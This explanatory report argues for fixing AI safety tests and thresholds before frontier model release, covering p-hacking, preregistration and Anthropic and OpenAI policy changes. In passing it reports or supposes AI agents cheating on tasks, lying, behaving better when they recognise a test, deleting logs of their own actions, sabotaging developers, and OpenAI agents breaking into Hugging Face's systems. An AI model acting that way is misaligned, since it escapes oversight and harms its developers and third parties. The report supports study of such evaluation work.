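# Fixing Safety Tests Before a Frontier AI Model Is Released

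## Frontier models, safety tests and the stages before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The same model can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build such models. Before a company releases a new one to the public, it runs evaluations, which are planned tests with set tasks and scoring methods. Many evaluations measure how useful the model is. Others are safety tests, which look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and for misbehaviour, such as deceiving users. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to put around it.

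These decisions raise the question of whether the developer must settle its tests, and the results that would block a release, in advance. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, recording their hypotheses, methods and scoring rules before they see the data. If developers must do the same, the deadline could fall before the public release, before the company's own first use of the model, or before the training that produces it. Another question is whether anyone can write a test for an ability that no model has yet shown. The answers depend a good deal on how companies build models and on what a test result can prove.

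### From pretraining to later updates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped write, divides AI development into six stages that overlap in practice. Developers collect data, pretrain a model on it, refine the model in post-training, combine it with other software, deploy it, and then monitor and update it.

During pretraining, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images and other data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Before pretraining starts, staff have only earlier models to test, but they can write tasks and try them out on those. Once it is under way, the developer can save checkpoints, which are versions of the model at particular points in its training, and run automatic tests of knowledge and skill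 on them. Tests of behaviour are less useful this early. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet learned to act as an assistant, so the way it treats a user reveals little about the finished product.

Post-training turns the base model into something that people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, human raters or a program reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. This produces a series of checkpoints, which can differ in capability and behaviour. Developers can test for both dangerous skills and behaviour at this stage, but a result holds only for the checkpoint tested. If training continues for another month, the result is evidence about an earlier version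 of the model that the public will get. Developers can also carry out checks during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. Staff may use the model to write code or help with research while the public still has its predecessor. The developer can now run its full set of tests on a nearly finished model and watch it do real work, which set tasks don't fully reproduce. Internal use also carries risks, because a misbehaving model can do damage inside the company's systems before any outsider has seen it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) places alignment tests at this stage. The company plans to contain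 models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, during the earlier research stage, and to guard against misuse and misalignment at scale during external deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know especially little about internal deployment.

A company may then give selected customers access. By this time the model is usually part of a larger system, with filters that block harmful requests and answers, and software that lets it search the web or operate other programs. The company can test that whole system. The first customers and invited testers will also use it in ways the staff did not think of, and if something goes wrong, the company has only a small number of known users to cut off.

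General release makes the model available to the public or to all customers. Some developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access through a website or a programming interface, which lets them monitor use, add safeguards and withdraw the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. These developers cannot recall the weights, and users can remove the safeguards more easily, so the tests before release are the last ones that can keep the model out of circulation. After release, anyone with access can run tests. Gray Swan's researchers, for example, write safety benchmarks, run each new release on them and publish the results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

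Developers keep fine-tuning models and connecting them to new tools after release. These updates can change a model's abilities and behaviour, so the results of safety tests run before release may no longer hold.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the tester makes it try. For example, a tester might give the model a copy of a server with a hidden security flaw and the tools a human attacker would use, then see whether it breaks in. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave. One of Gray Swan's benchmarks gives AI agents (models that act through software tools) ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat to complete them, averaged over 25 scenarios.

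What a model can do may differ from what it tends to do. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), a model has a capability, roughly, if it would usually succeed at a task when it tried. A model may know how to instruct somebody in making a biological weapon and still refuse to do so. Researchers call such tendencies propensities, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. Some developers report on capabilities and propensities separately. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model, distinguishes the tasks the model can complete from the behaviours it may show while completing them.

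The phrase "safety evaluation" does not always distinguish tests of a model's capabilities from tests of its behaviour. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses it only for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* uses it for tests of both capabilities and behaviour.

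The forum, an industry body, sorts the tests by method and by purpose. The methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks, usually scored automatically, that allow comparison across models and over time. In red-teaming, people (or sometimes programs) act as attackers and search for weaknesses, which can reveal risks that nobody had listed. In a controlled trial, researchers give the model to one group of people but not another and compare how the two groups perform.

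The forum's list, sorted by purpose, begins with maximal capability evaluations, which measure the upper limit of a harmful ability. The tester may use every available means, including further training and extra software, but should have a specific attacker in mind, such as someone who has stolen the weights but lacks the computing power to retrain the model much. The forum places these tests at the point where the model is most powerful, typically after it has learned to follow instructions and before the developer adds guardrails. Safeguard evaluations come afterwards and measure how much of the harmful ability users can still reach, mostly by clever prompting. The forum recommends repeating them whenever the developer changes the training data or the safeguards, trains the model further, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system. Uplift studies measure how much a model adds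 to what a person could do without it. In the forum's example, one group attempts steps in synthesizing a pathogen with the model's help, and the other has only web search.

Nearly all of this concerns people who misuse a model. The taxonomy has no category for a model that deceives or cheats without being asked. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) addresses this behavior with fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers deliberately stress the model's alignment.

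### What a pass proves

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) urges readers to treat a safety test as an experiment and to ask what the testers measured and which claims the measurement supports. The answers differ for the two types of evaluation.

A model passes a safety test when the result gives the developer no reason to withhold it. On a capability evaluation, this means the model failed the tasks. It may have failed because it lacks the ability, but also because the prompt was clumsy, it had no access to a tool it needed, or it refused. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it. Testers observe only performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives the example of a system with high communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely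 to succeed at persuasion tasks despite its skill.

Evaluators put effort into elicitation, the prompting, tools or extra training that bring out what a model can do. If the elicitation was thorough, a pass supports the strong conclusion that the model *could not* do what was tested, whether its users are malicious or careless and whatever its own inclinations. That conclusion may stop being true after release if somebody finds a better prompt or builds better tools. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. It also calls for safety margins, and the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

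A pass on an alignment evaluation supports the weaker claim that the model *did not* misbehave in the situations the testers tried, though it may have been able to. Suppose an agent cheats in none of 1,000 independent runs. By a standard statistical rule, *n* clean runs are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. Here that is 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 cases in a million similar tasks. This bound assumes that the test resembles real use. It no longer applies if users bring the model different kinds of situations, or if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it.

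Even with better elicitation, tests cannot prove that a model is unable to cheat, because a model may be able to cheat without doing so in any test. Examining the model's inner workings might one day give firmer assurance. But *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues that researchers do not yet understand those workings well enough to judge safety rigorously, so practically all useful assessments look at behaviour.

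Bad results also differ in how much they prove. A single successful break-in on a fair test proves that the model has the ability, but after a single lie the developer still has to find out how often the model lies and under what conditions.

### System cards, outside evaluators and thresholds

Much of what the public learns about these tests comes from system cards, the reports on a model's tests and safeguards that developers usually publish at release. By then the company has decided to release the model, so criticism of its choice of tests comes too late to affect that release.

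External evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are organisations outside the developer that test its models. Some governments have their own, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute also publishes research on the tests themselves. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), for instance, adapts a statistical method from psychological testing to shorten safety benchmarks and audit models.

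The developer has considerable influence over the terms on which outsiders work. In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as groups that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and to some of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI approves each staff member, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions before the report is published. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the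 full findings. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding such work amid questions about the state of the science and the independence of the field.

A developer's frontier safety framework is a published policy that sets out which risks it tests for, when it tests, and what it promises to do with the results. METR introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies cover when or how often the company will test. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

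Nine also contain capability thresholds, which are results named beforehand that trigger a stated action, such as added safeguards or a halted release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The framework may change, because OpenAI was already rewriting it in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

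Thresholds of this sort describe a danger in the world, such as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That example is from the version of Anthropic's policy covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nobody can safely test that ability from start to finish, so developers run stand-in tests and choose a score that counts as a warning. OpenAI sets such scores beforehand under its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A low score on some of these tests can help rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. The company then considers other evidence, including expert red-teaming and outside evaluations, and reaches what it calls a "holistic judgment". A developer can therefore name the dangerous ability and the warning score in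 advance, yet leave open what it will conclude when a model reaches that score.

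## What it means to fix a test in advance

The warning score is one of several things that a developer can settle before it sees how a model performs. Take a hypothetical company that wants to know whether its next model could attack a corporate network. It can fix seven parts of the test:

- The question: whether the model can take over a small company's network without human help. "Is it good at hacking?" would be too vague, because almost any result could count as an answer.
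- The tasks: say, ten copies of a practice network, with one attempt at each.
- The elicitation: the prompts, the tools, the computing budget and any extra training.
- The scoring rule: what counts as a takeover, and how to treat refusals, crashes and attempts that get most of the way.
- The threshold: for example, two takeovers in ten attempts.
- The action that follows: the company holds the release until it has added certain safeguards and tested them.
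- The promise to publish the result, even if it is embarrassing or the company shelves the model.

Most of these contain smaller choices. Under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, testers also register the score they expect and the deviations from the plan they will allow. They check the test items and the scoring code before the run.

A company can test a model at length before release without fixing any of this in advance. Suppose its staff spend three weeks having the model attack practice networks, rewording the prompts as they go and dropping networks that keep crashing. The model takes over three networks out of forty, and the staff then meet to decide whether that is a lot. They may have learned a great deal about the model, but outsiders can't tell whether the staff would have accepted five takeovers, or whether the model did best on the networks they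 dropped.

### Preregistration, threshold commitments and secret items

To preregister a test, the testers record their plan before they have any data, usually in a public registry that stamps the date. A test can take place before a model's release without being preregistered. Preregistration does not oblige anyone to act on the result, so a developer could preregister a test, see its model fail and release the model anyway.

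A threshold commitment specifies what a company will do in response to a test result, in the form "if the model does X, we do Y". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met the company's definition of "High" risk, and OpenAI added safeguards and a programme of restricted access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a hacking exercise in six out of ten attempts, compared with two out of ten for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the result triggered no action under that policy. Even a company with a threshold may leave the tasks, prompts and scoring undecided, which gives it some freedom to decide whether the model has done X.

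Some testers also keep their test items secret. Gray Swan does this so the items stay out of training data, where a model could learn the answers. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model for that particular test, but the people who hold the items can still change the scoring rule after seeing the results.

Testers can combine secrecy with preregistration. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a protocol for auditing AI systems that do research. The auditors register the task, budgets, stopping rule and analysis, and the evaluator keeps the final scores sealed until the choice of output to score is final. Every audit that starts, finished or not, uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, so nobody can quietly restart until a run goes well. A tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the test file, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone edited a question.

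### Choosing among scoring rules

Suppose that a model is unsafe and that the testers could defend any of five scoring rules. For example, one rule counts only complete takeovers, and another leaves out runs that crashed. Each rule has a 20 per cent chance of passing the model, independently of the others. If the testers can choose a rule after seeing the results, they have about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes the model.

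If the testers choose one rule beforehand, the unsafe model passes 20 per cent of the time. If they choose afterwards and want the model to pass, they need only one of the five rules to pass it. The chance that all five fail it is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, so they can find a rule that passes it about 67 per cent of the time.

Real scoring rules would rarely be independent, since they grade the same answers. If all five always agreed, the figure would stay at 20 per cent. If they agreed in half of all cases and were independent in the rest, the figure would be about 44 per cent. More choices raise it further, and ten independent rules would give 89 per cent. Prompts, task lists and ways of handling refusals all add choices.

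Scientists call this p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until one gives the desired result. It doesn't require dishonesty, because someone who already believes the model is safe will tend to think the rule that passes it is the most sensible of the five.

A rule fixed in advance can still be a poor one, and the rule in the example lets through an unsafe model one time in five. The testers could instead register all five rules and require the model to pass every one. If the rules were independent, an unsafe model would then get through about 3 times in 10,000, but more of the safe models would fail too.

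*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much such choices matter in real safety tests. It scored 60,112 responses from six leading models on four safety benchmarks. For one benchmark, which tests whether models refuse the right requests, the registered plan was to have another AI model grade the answers. Using a simpler program that looks for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. In a separate experiment, replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions moved measured safety by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points. The grading method changed along with the format, so the shift reflects the measurement more than the models themselves.

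### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The 25 trials published from 2000 on had all registered in advance in ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers had to declare their main outcome, while none of the 30 earlier trials had registered in advance. Of the earlier trials, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 (8 per cent) of the later ones.

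Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been able to choose their main outcome at the end, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones. This is more direct evidence than the fall in the success rate, because it compares what the same trials reported as their main result with what they could have reported.

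The fall has other possible causes. Registration began for every trial at once, so its effect cannot be separated from those of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add much. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Journals tightened their reporting standards. Several of the early successes concerned weight or blood pressure, while most of the later trials counted heart attacks, strokes or deaths. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a switch to tougher comparisons, since about 60 per cent of trials used a placebo in both periods, but they do not claim that registration caused the fall.

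In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper before the researchers collect any data. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), more than 300 journals have adopted the format since 2013. The researchers can later make only minor changes, with the editor's approval, though they may add exploratory analyses. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard papers from roughly the same years. The first hypothesis held up in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the standard papers.

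The registered reports and standard papers tested different sorts of ideas. Scheel (2019) found in *Positive result rates in psychology*, a conference version with a slightly different sample, that 42 of 68 registered reports replicated earlier work and none of the standard papers did. But only 54 per cent of the registered reports on new questions had positive results, so replication explains at most part of the gap. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

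Registered reports combine a fixed plan with outside review and a guarantee of publication, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes. The evidence for ordinary preregistration, which has neither the review nor the guarantee, is weaker. Studies in psychology disagree on whether it lowers the share of positive results.

Researchers in both fields were tempted to report success, while a developer with a model to sell is tempted to report a pass, which on a capability evaluation means finding no dangerous capability. If the lesson from those fields carries over, fixing tests in advance should make more models fail, and the promise to publish would matter most for those failures. Little data exists to check this, because preregistration is "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, according to Gringras.

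### Preregistering experiments with AI agents

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes making preregistration standard for behavioural experiments on AI. In these experiments, researchers put agents through economic games, moral dilemmas and similar tasks, either as stand-ins for people or to study the agents themselves. The cost of human participants normally limits p-hacking, as do the fixed questions and scores of standard benchmarks. Experiments on agents have neither limit, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies, and the researcher writes the prompts.

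To show the effect, Vaccaro tested whether models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. The test combined nine models with different prompts, questions, anchors and rules for outliers, producing 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed reverse anchoring, some showed none, and some showed effects well above the usual human range. A researcher could have picked a few versions and reported a consistent finding across three families of models.

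Researchers who use Vaccaro's template record the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, the limit on retries and how they will treat refusals. If an AI model grades the answers, they also fix its version and instructions. They disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried, and say which analyses will test a hypothesis and which are exploratory.

Vaccaro argues that a test should be fixed in advance even if anyone can rerun it inexpensively, because a rerun repeats only the version the researcher chose to publish and doesn't show which versions came before it. A harder objection to answer is that a researcher could try different versions first and then register the one with the best result. Disclosing the pilot tests helps only if the researcher is honest about them.

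*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes getting around this by registering the whole analysis, then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. Nobody can tune a prompt on a model they cannot yet run. The team tested this on two labelling tasks in which the true effect was zero, using 20 models and 11 set-ups. In one task, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and 23 combinations of model and set-up gave a false finding. On the next model, 17 of the 23 disappeared. In the other task, models judged which of two days of eating had fewer calories, and 32 of 44 false findings disappeared. On the first model released after the team's own preregistration, 6 of 7 false findings disappeared.

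Many of the 44 false findings in the calorie figures may have been luck. A false finding there meant that a model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 cases, and a model that guessed would do that about three times in ten. A rerun on fresh data would also have exposed the lucky results.

Developers' staff can use a model long before its public release, so developers would have to fix the plan before they have the first checkpoint they can test. A frozen test may also fail to work on a new model. In the calorie task, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave no usable answers in any of the 11 set-ups. Thomas and colleagues had a rule for this case and excluded the model. A developer testing for a dangerous ability would need a different rule, since a model should not pass just because the test did not work.

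### Confirmatory and exploratory results

In a confirmatory analysis, researchers test a hypothesis they fixed beforehand, while in an exploratory analysis they look through the data for something worth testing. Both can be good science, but an exploratory result is more likely to arise by chance, so it deserves less confidence until someone repeats it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial whose main outcome was registered in advance. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the making of a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of 77 people did so with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of 76 without (6.6 per cent), so the trial found no significant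 benefit.

With so few successes, though, the trial could not rule out a large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to more than two and a half times it. The researchers therefore pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, an estimate they labelled post hoc. Among people who attended nearly every session, the AI group also did significantly better at growing cells, with 80 per cent succeeding against 63 per cent.

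Without a registered main outcome, a company that wanted reassurance could have led with the first result, and a group that wanted to raise the alarm could have led with the last. Registration lets readers see which result the researchers had committed to treating as the main one. Readers can still consider the others, and a government worried about biological weapons would have reason to look at all three.

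### When the plan meets a surprise

Testers may discover halfway through a test that the grader is broken. In a side experiment by Gringras, a faulty text-matching rule produced a false gap of 48 percentage points in factual recall scores. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers beside their scores. Keeping to a plan that marks correct answers wrong would be pointless. The testers can repair the grader, rescore every saved answer, and publish both the old and new scores, leaving the threshold unchanged. The greater danger is that staff look for errors only when a model has failed, and so correct only the mistakes that count against it. A plan can prevent this by requiring them to check a random sample of answers whatever the result.

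Testers may also discover a better elicitation method after testing begins. For example, in the second week someone might find a prompt that doubles the model's success rate at breaking into networks. On a capability evaluation, testers who reported only the registered prompt's score would be giving a figure they know is too low. They can run both prompts, use the registered one for comparison with earlier models, and apply the threshold to the higher score. This causes some false alarms, but it gives a developer little room to cheat, because the extra prompt can never turn a fail into a pass. A change that makes the model look safer needs stricter control, such as approval from someone outside the team.

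The plan can also allow for discoveries by fixing the budget and stopping point of the search for better prompts, but not the prompts themselves. Vaccaro accepts such staged designs if the researchers write the rules first, for example that they will switch to harder questions if the model gets more than 90 per cent right in a pilot run. On an alignment evaluation, a new prompt may change what the test measures. If a model lies more often under a new kind of pressure, that does not show the old figure was wrong, so the testers should report a rate for each situation.

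The last case is a worrying behaviour that testers find by chance. For example, the model might delete the logs of its own actions during the network test. The plan contains no hypothesis or threshold for this. One sighting doesn't give a reliable rate, since the testers noticed the behaviour only because it happened. They can report it as exploratory, write a new test for it and run that test on fresh tasks. The company can hold the release without waiting for those results. It can even fix this response in advance, without predicting the behaviour, by promising that any unforeseen behaviour above a stated severity will stop a release until someone has investigated.

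### Dated amendments and silent changes

If testers change a plan silently, readers see only the version that produced the published result. A dated amendment keeps the old rule on record beside the new one, with the reason for the change and what the testers had already seen. Many registries preserve earlier versions for this purpose, according to FORRT, a group that teaches open research methods. It advises listing every change and explaining how each one affected the results.

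An amendment protects best against bias when the testers make it before they see any outcomes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers revised a preregistered forecast on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the corresponding results.

Later amendments are weaker than commitments made in advance. Gringras began collecting data before realising that the questions registered as a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, tested knowledge about AI instead. An addendum added new questions and kept the old ones as a control. A numbered log lists further departures from the plan, including a different statistical model, a sixth AI model and a configuration error that halved the planned output limit for some runs. Readers can decide which of these matter. Testers who change a scoring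 rule or a threshold after seeing the scores can still report the result under both versions, as can a company that revises the thresholds in its safety framework.

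## The argument for fixing tests before release, and the objections

Readers can see from a dated amendment that a company has changed its rules, but the amendment does nothing to stop the company from changing them. People who want developers to bind themselves more firmly can build their case from four premises:

1. People who know a model's results and want to launch it will read doubtful results favourably.
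2. That pressure grows as the launch date nears.
3. Nobody can undo some kinds of harm after a release, most plainly when the developer has published the weights.
4. Outsiders can hold a developer only to a standard it stated beforehand.

If all four are true, a developer should settle its tests, its thresholds and its response to each result before it releases a model, and ideally before anyone has seen the model's scores.

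### What each premise supports

The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to test a model before release, but not to fix a threshold, because a company can find a danger in time without one. The reason to fix the threshold before the results arrive is that people tend to interpret results favourably. Launch pressure is a reason to fix it well ahead of the launch. It is also some reason to test early, since a bad result is easier to act on before the company has announced a release date. The need for outside accountability is a reason both to fix the threshold and to publish it.

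Suppose that developers plan to release 1,000 models, 20 of which are dangerous. Without tests, all 20 are released. Tests flag 16 of them, but staff explain away four of those results, so those four are released along with the four that the tests missed. Testing has cut the number of dangerous releases from 20 to eight, and a threshold that nobody can reinterpret would halve it again to four. That halving matters more when the harm is irreversible, because a company that can withdraw a model and repair the damage can tolerate more mistakes.

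### Anthropic's security standard and Claude Opus 4

Clinical trials and psychology offer some evidence that researchers who can choose their outcome measure after seeing the results tend to report success. For AI developers, the best-documented evidence is companies' changes to their own policies.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, included protections against misuse by customers and against theft of the model's weights. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the part about theft. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the company had to guard against. The new version excluded every sophisticated insider, defined as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The company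 still had to guard against employees without such access.

Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The main danger at this level was that many people might use an unguarded model to make weapons. That was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft of the model's weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so insider theft added little to the risk. For models that could automate AI research, the company was more worried about sabotage by the models themselves.

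The timing fits the premise about launch pressure but doesn't prove it. Anthropic may already have met the stricter standard, or its staff may have noticed a flaw in the wording only when they had to apply it. But Anthropic mentions no new discovery in the changelog, and it could have reasoned the same way in October 2024, when it clarified which attackers the standard covered.

Anthropic interpreted the evidence about Claude Opus 4's abilities cautiously. It was not sure that the model needed ASL-3 but launched it under that standard anyway, explaining that this let staff develop and refine the protections before they needed them. Its policy also required staff to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless they could show it was far enough below. The claim that people will read doubtful results favourably is therefore too strong as it stands, because a rule about who bears the burden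 of doubt can prevent this. In this case, Anthropic instead loosened the safeguards that followed from the result, and a developer that fixes only a warning score can still do that.

A second dispute over the same launch concerned ASL-4, the next safety level, which Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy to define by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the May 2025 policy did not define ASL-4, and an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 version was outdated. Anthropic had formally dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. The 2025 policy did name the next dangerous abilities, such as substantial help to a state's weapons programme, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the policy left the matching safeguards largely undefined.

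### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when it replaced the whole policy. Under earlier versions, it committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. In the new version, it recommends demanding safeguards for the whole industry, says it cannot commit to following them on its own, and separately lists what it plans to do regardless of others.

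Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported still gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

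Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The company could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily comply, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

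None of these reasons concerns a particular launch. But the change came as Anthropic's models were approaching a threshold that would have been expensive to cross. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Pressure to change a standard may therefore grow as a model nears the threshold, even when no launch is close.

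The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the revision abandons many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the change at Anthropic, considers the specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better, on balance, than commitments the company would not follow in practice, but raises the concern that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

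If GovAI is right, the old promise would have failed just when people needed it. That is a reason for replacing it, but it also supports the premise that commercial pressure weakens standards.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research if the company has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards and its own fall short. It promises no delay in a close race against less careful rivals, where the pressure to launch is probably greatest, though it would "strongly consider" a pause.

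The company has also had trouble defining the research threshold those promises depend on. It rewrote the definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version covers a case in which AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but a slowdown in other factors keeps the overall pace the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. That may well be right, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company would have decided the same way with nothing at stake.

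### OpenAI's clause on rivals, and Astra

OpenAI wrote an exception for competitors' releases into its policy in advance. In April 2025 it announced that it might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

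A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if criminals can already get a dangerous ability from one company's model, a second company prevents little harm by withholding its own. The argument is weaker for alignment, because a model that sabotages its developer's systems adds a separate danger, however many badly behaved models other companies have released.

The clause is better than an unannounced change because outsiders knew about it beforehand, but they could check only one of its conditions, the public acknowledgement, and would have to take OpenAI's word for the rest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. Even if each company stays a little more careful than the rival it is responding to, the least careful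 company's standards limit how far the others may lower theirs.

OpenAI's treatment of its model Astra in 2026 shows what can happen when a company fixes the threshold but not the safeguards. Under its 2025 framework, if a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI had described the dangerous cyber abilities in some detail but had not yet written the standard for the safeguards.

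On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused only activities that did not meet its new security requirements. By then it was also dealing with a separate incident, in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. The company's largest planned run was still on hold then, and it restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

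OpenAI's response is evidence that developers do not always explain away bad results. It accepted an unwelcome result, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and added monitoring that it estimated would use roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. The Hugging Face incident makes it hard to say how much of this response was due to the threshold. But OpenAI was also setting the standard for safeguards in the same weeks that it was deciding whether Astra met it. If OpenAI had written the standard in 2025, outsiders could have compared Astra against it.

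### Standards that go out of date

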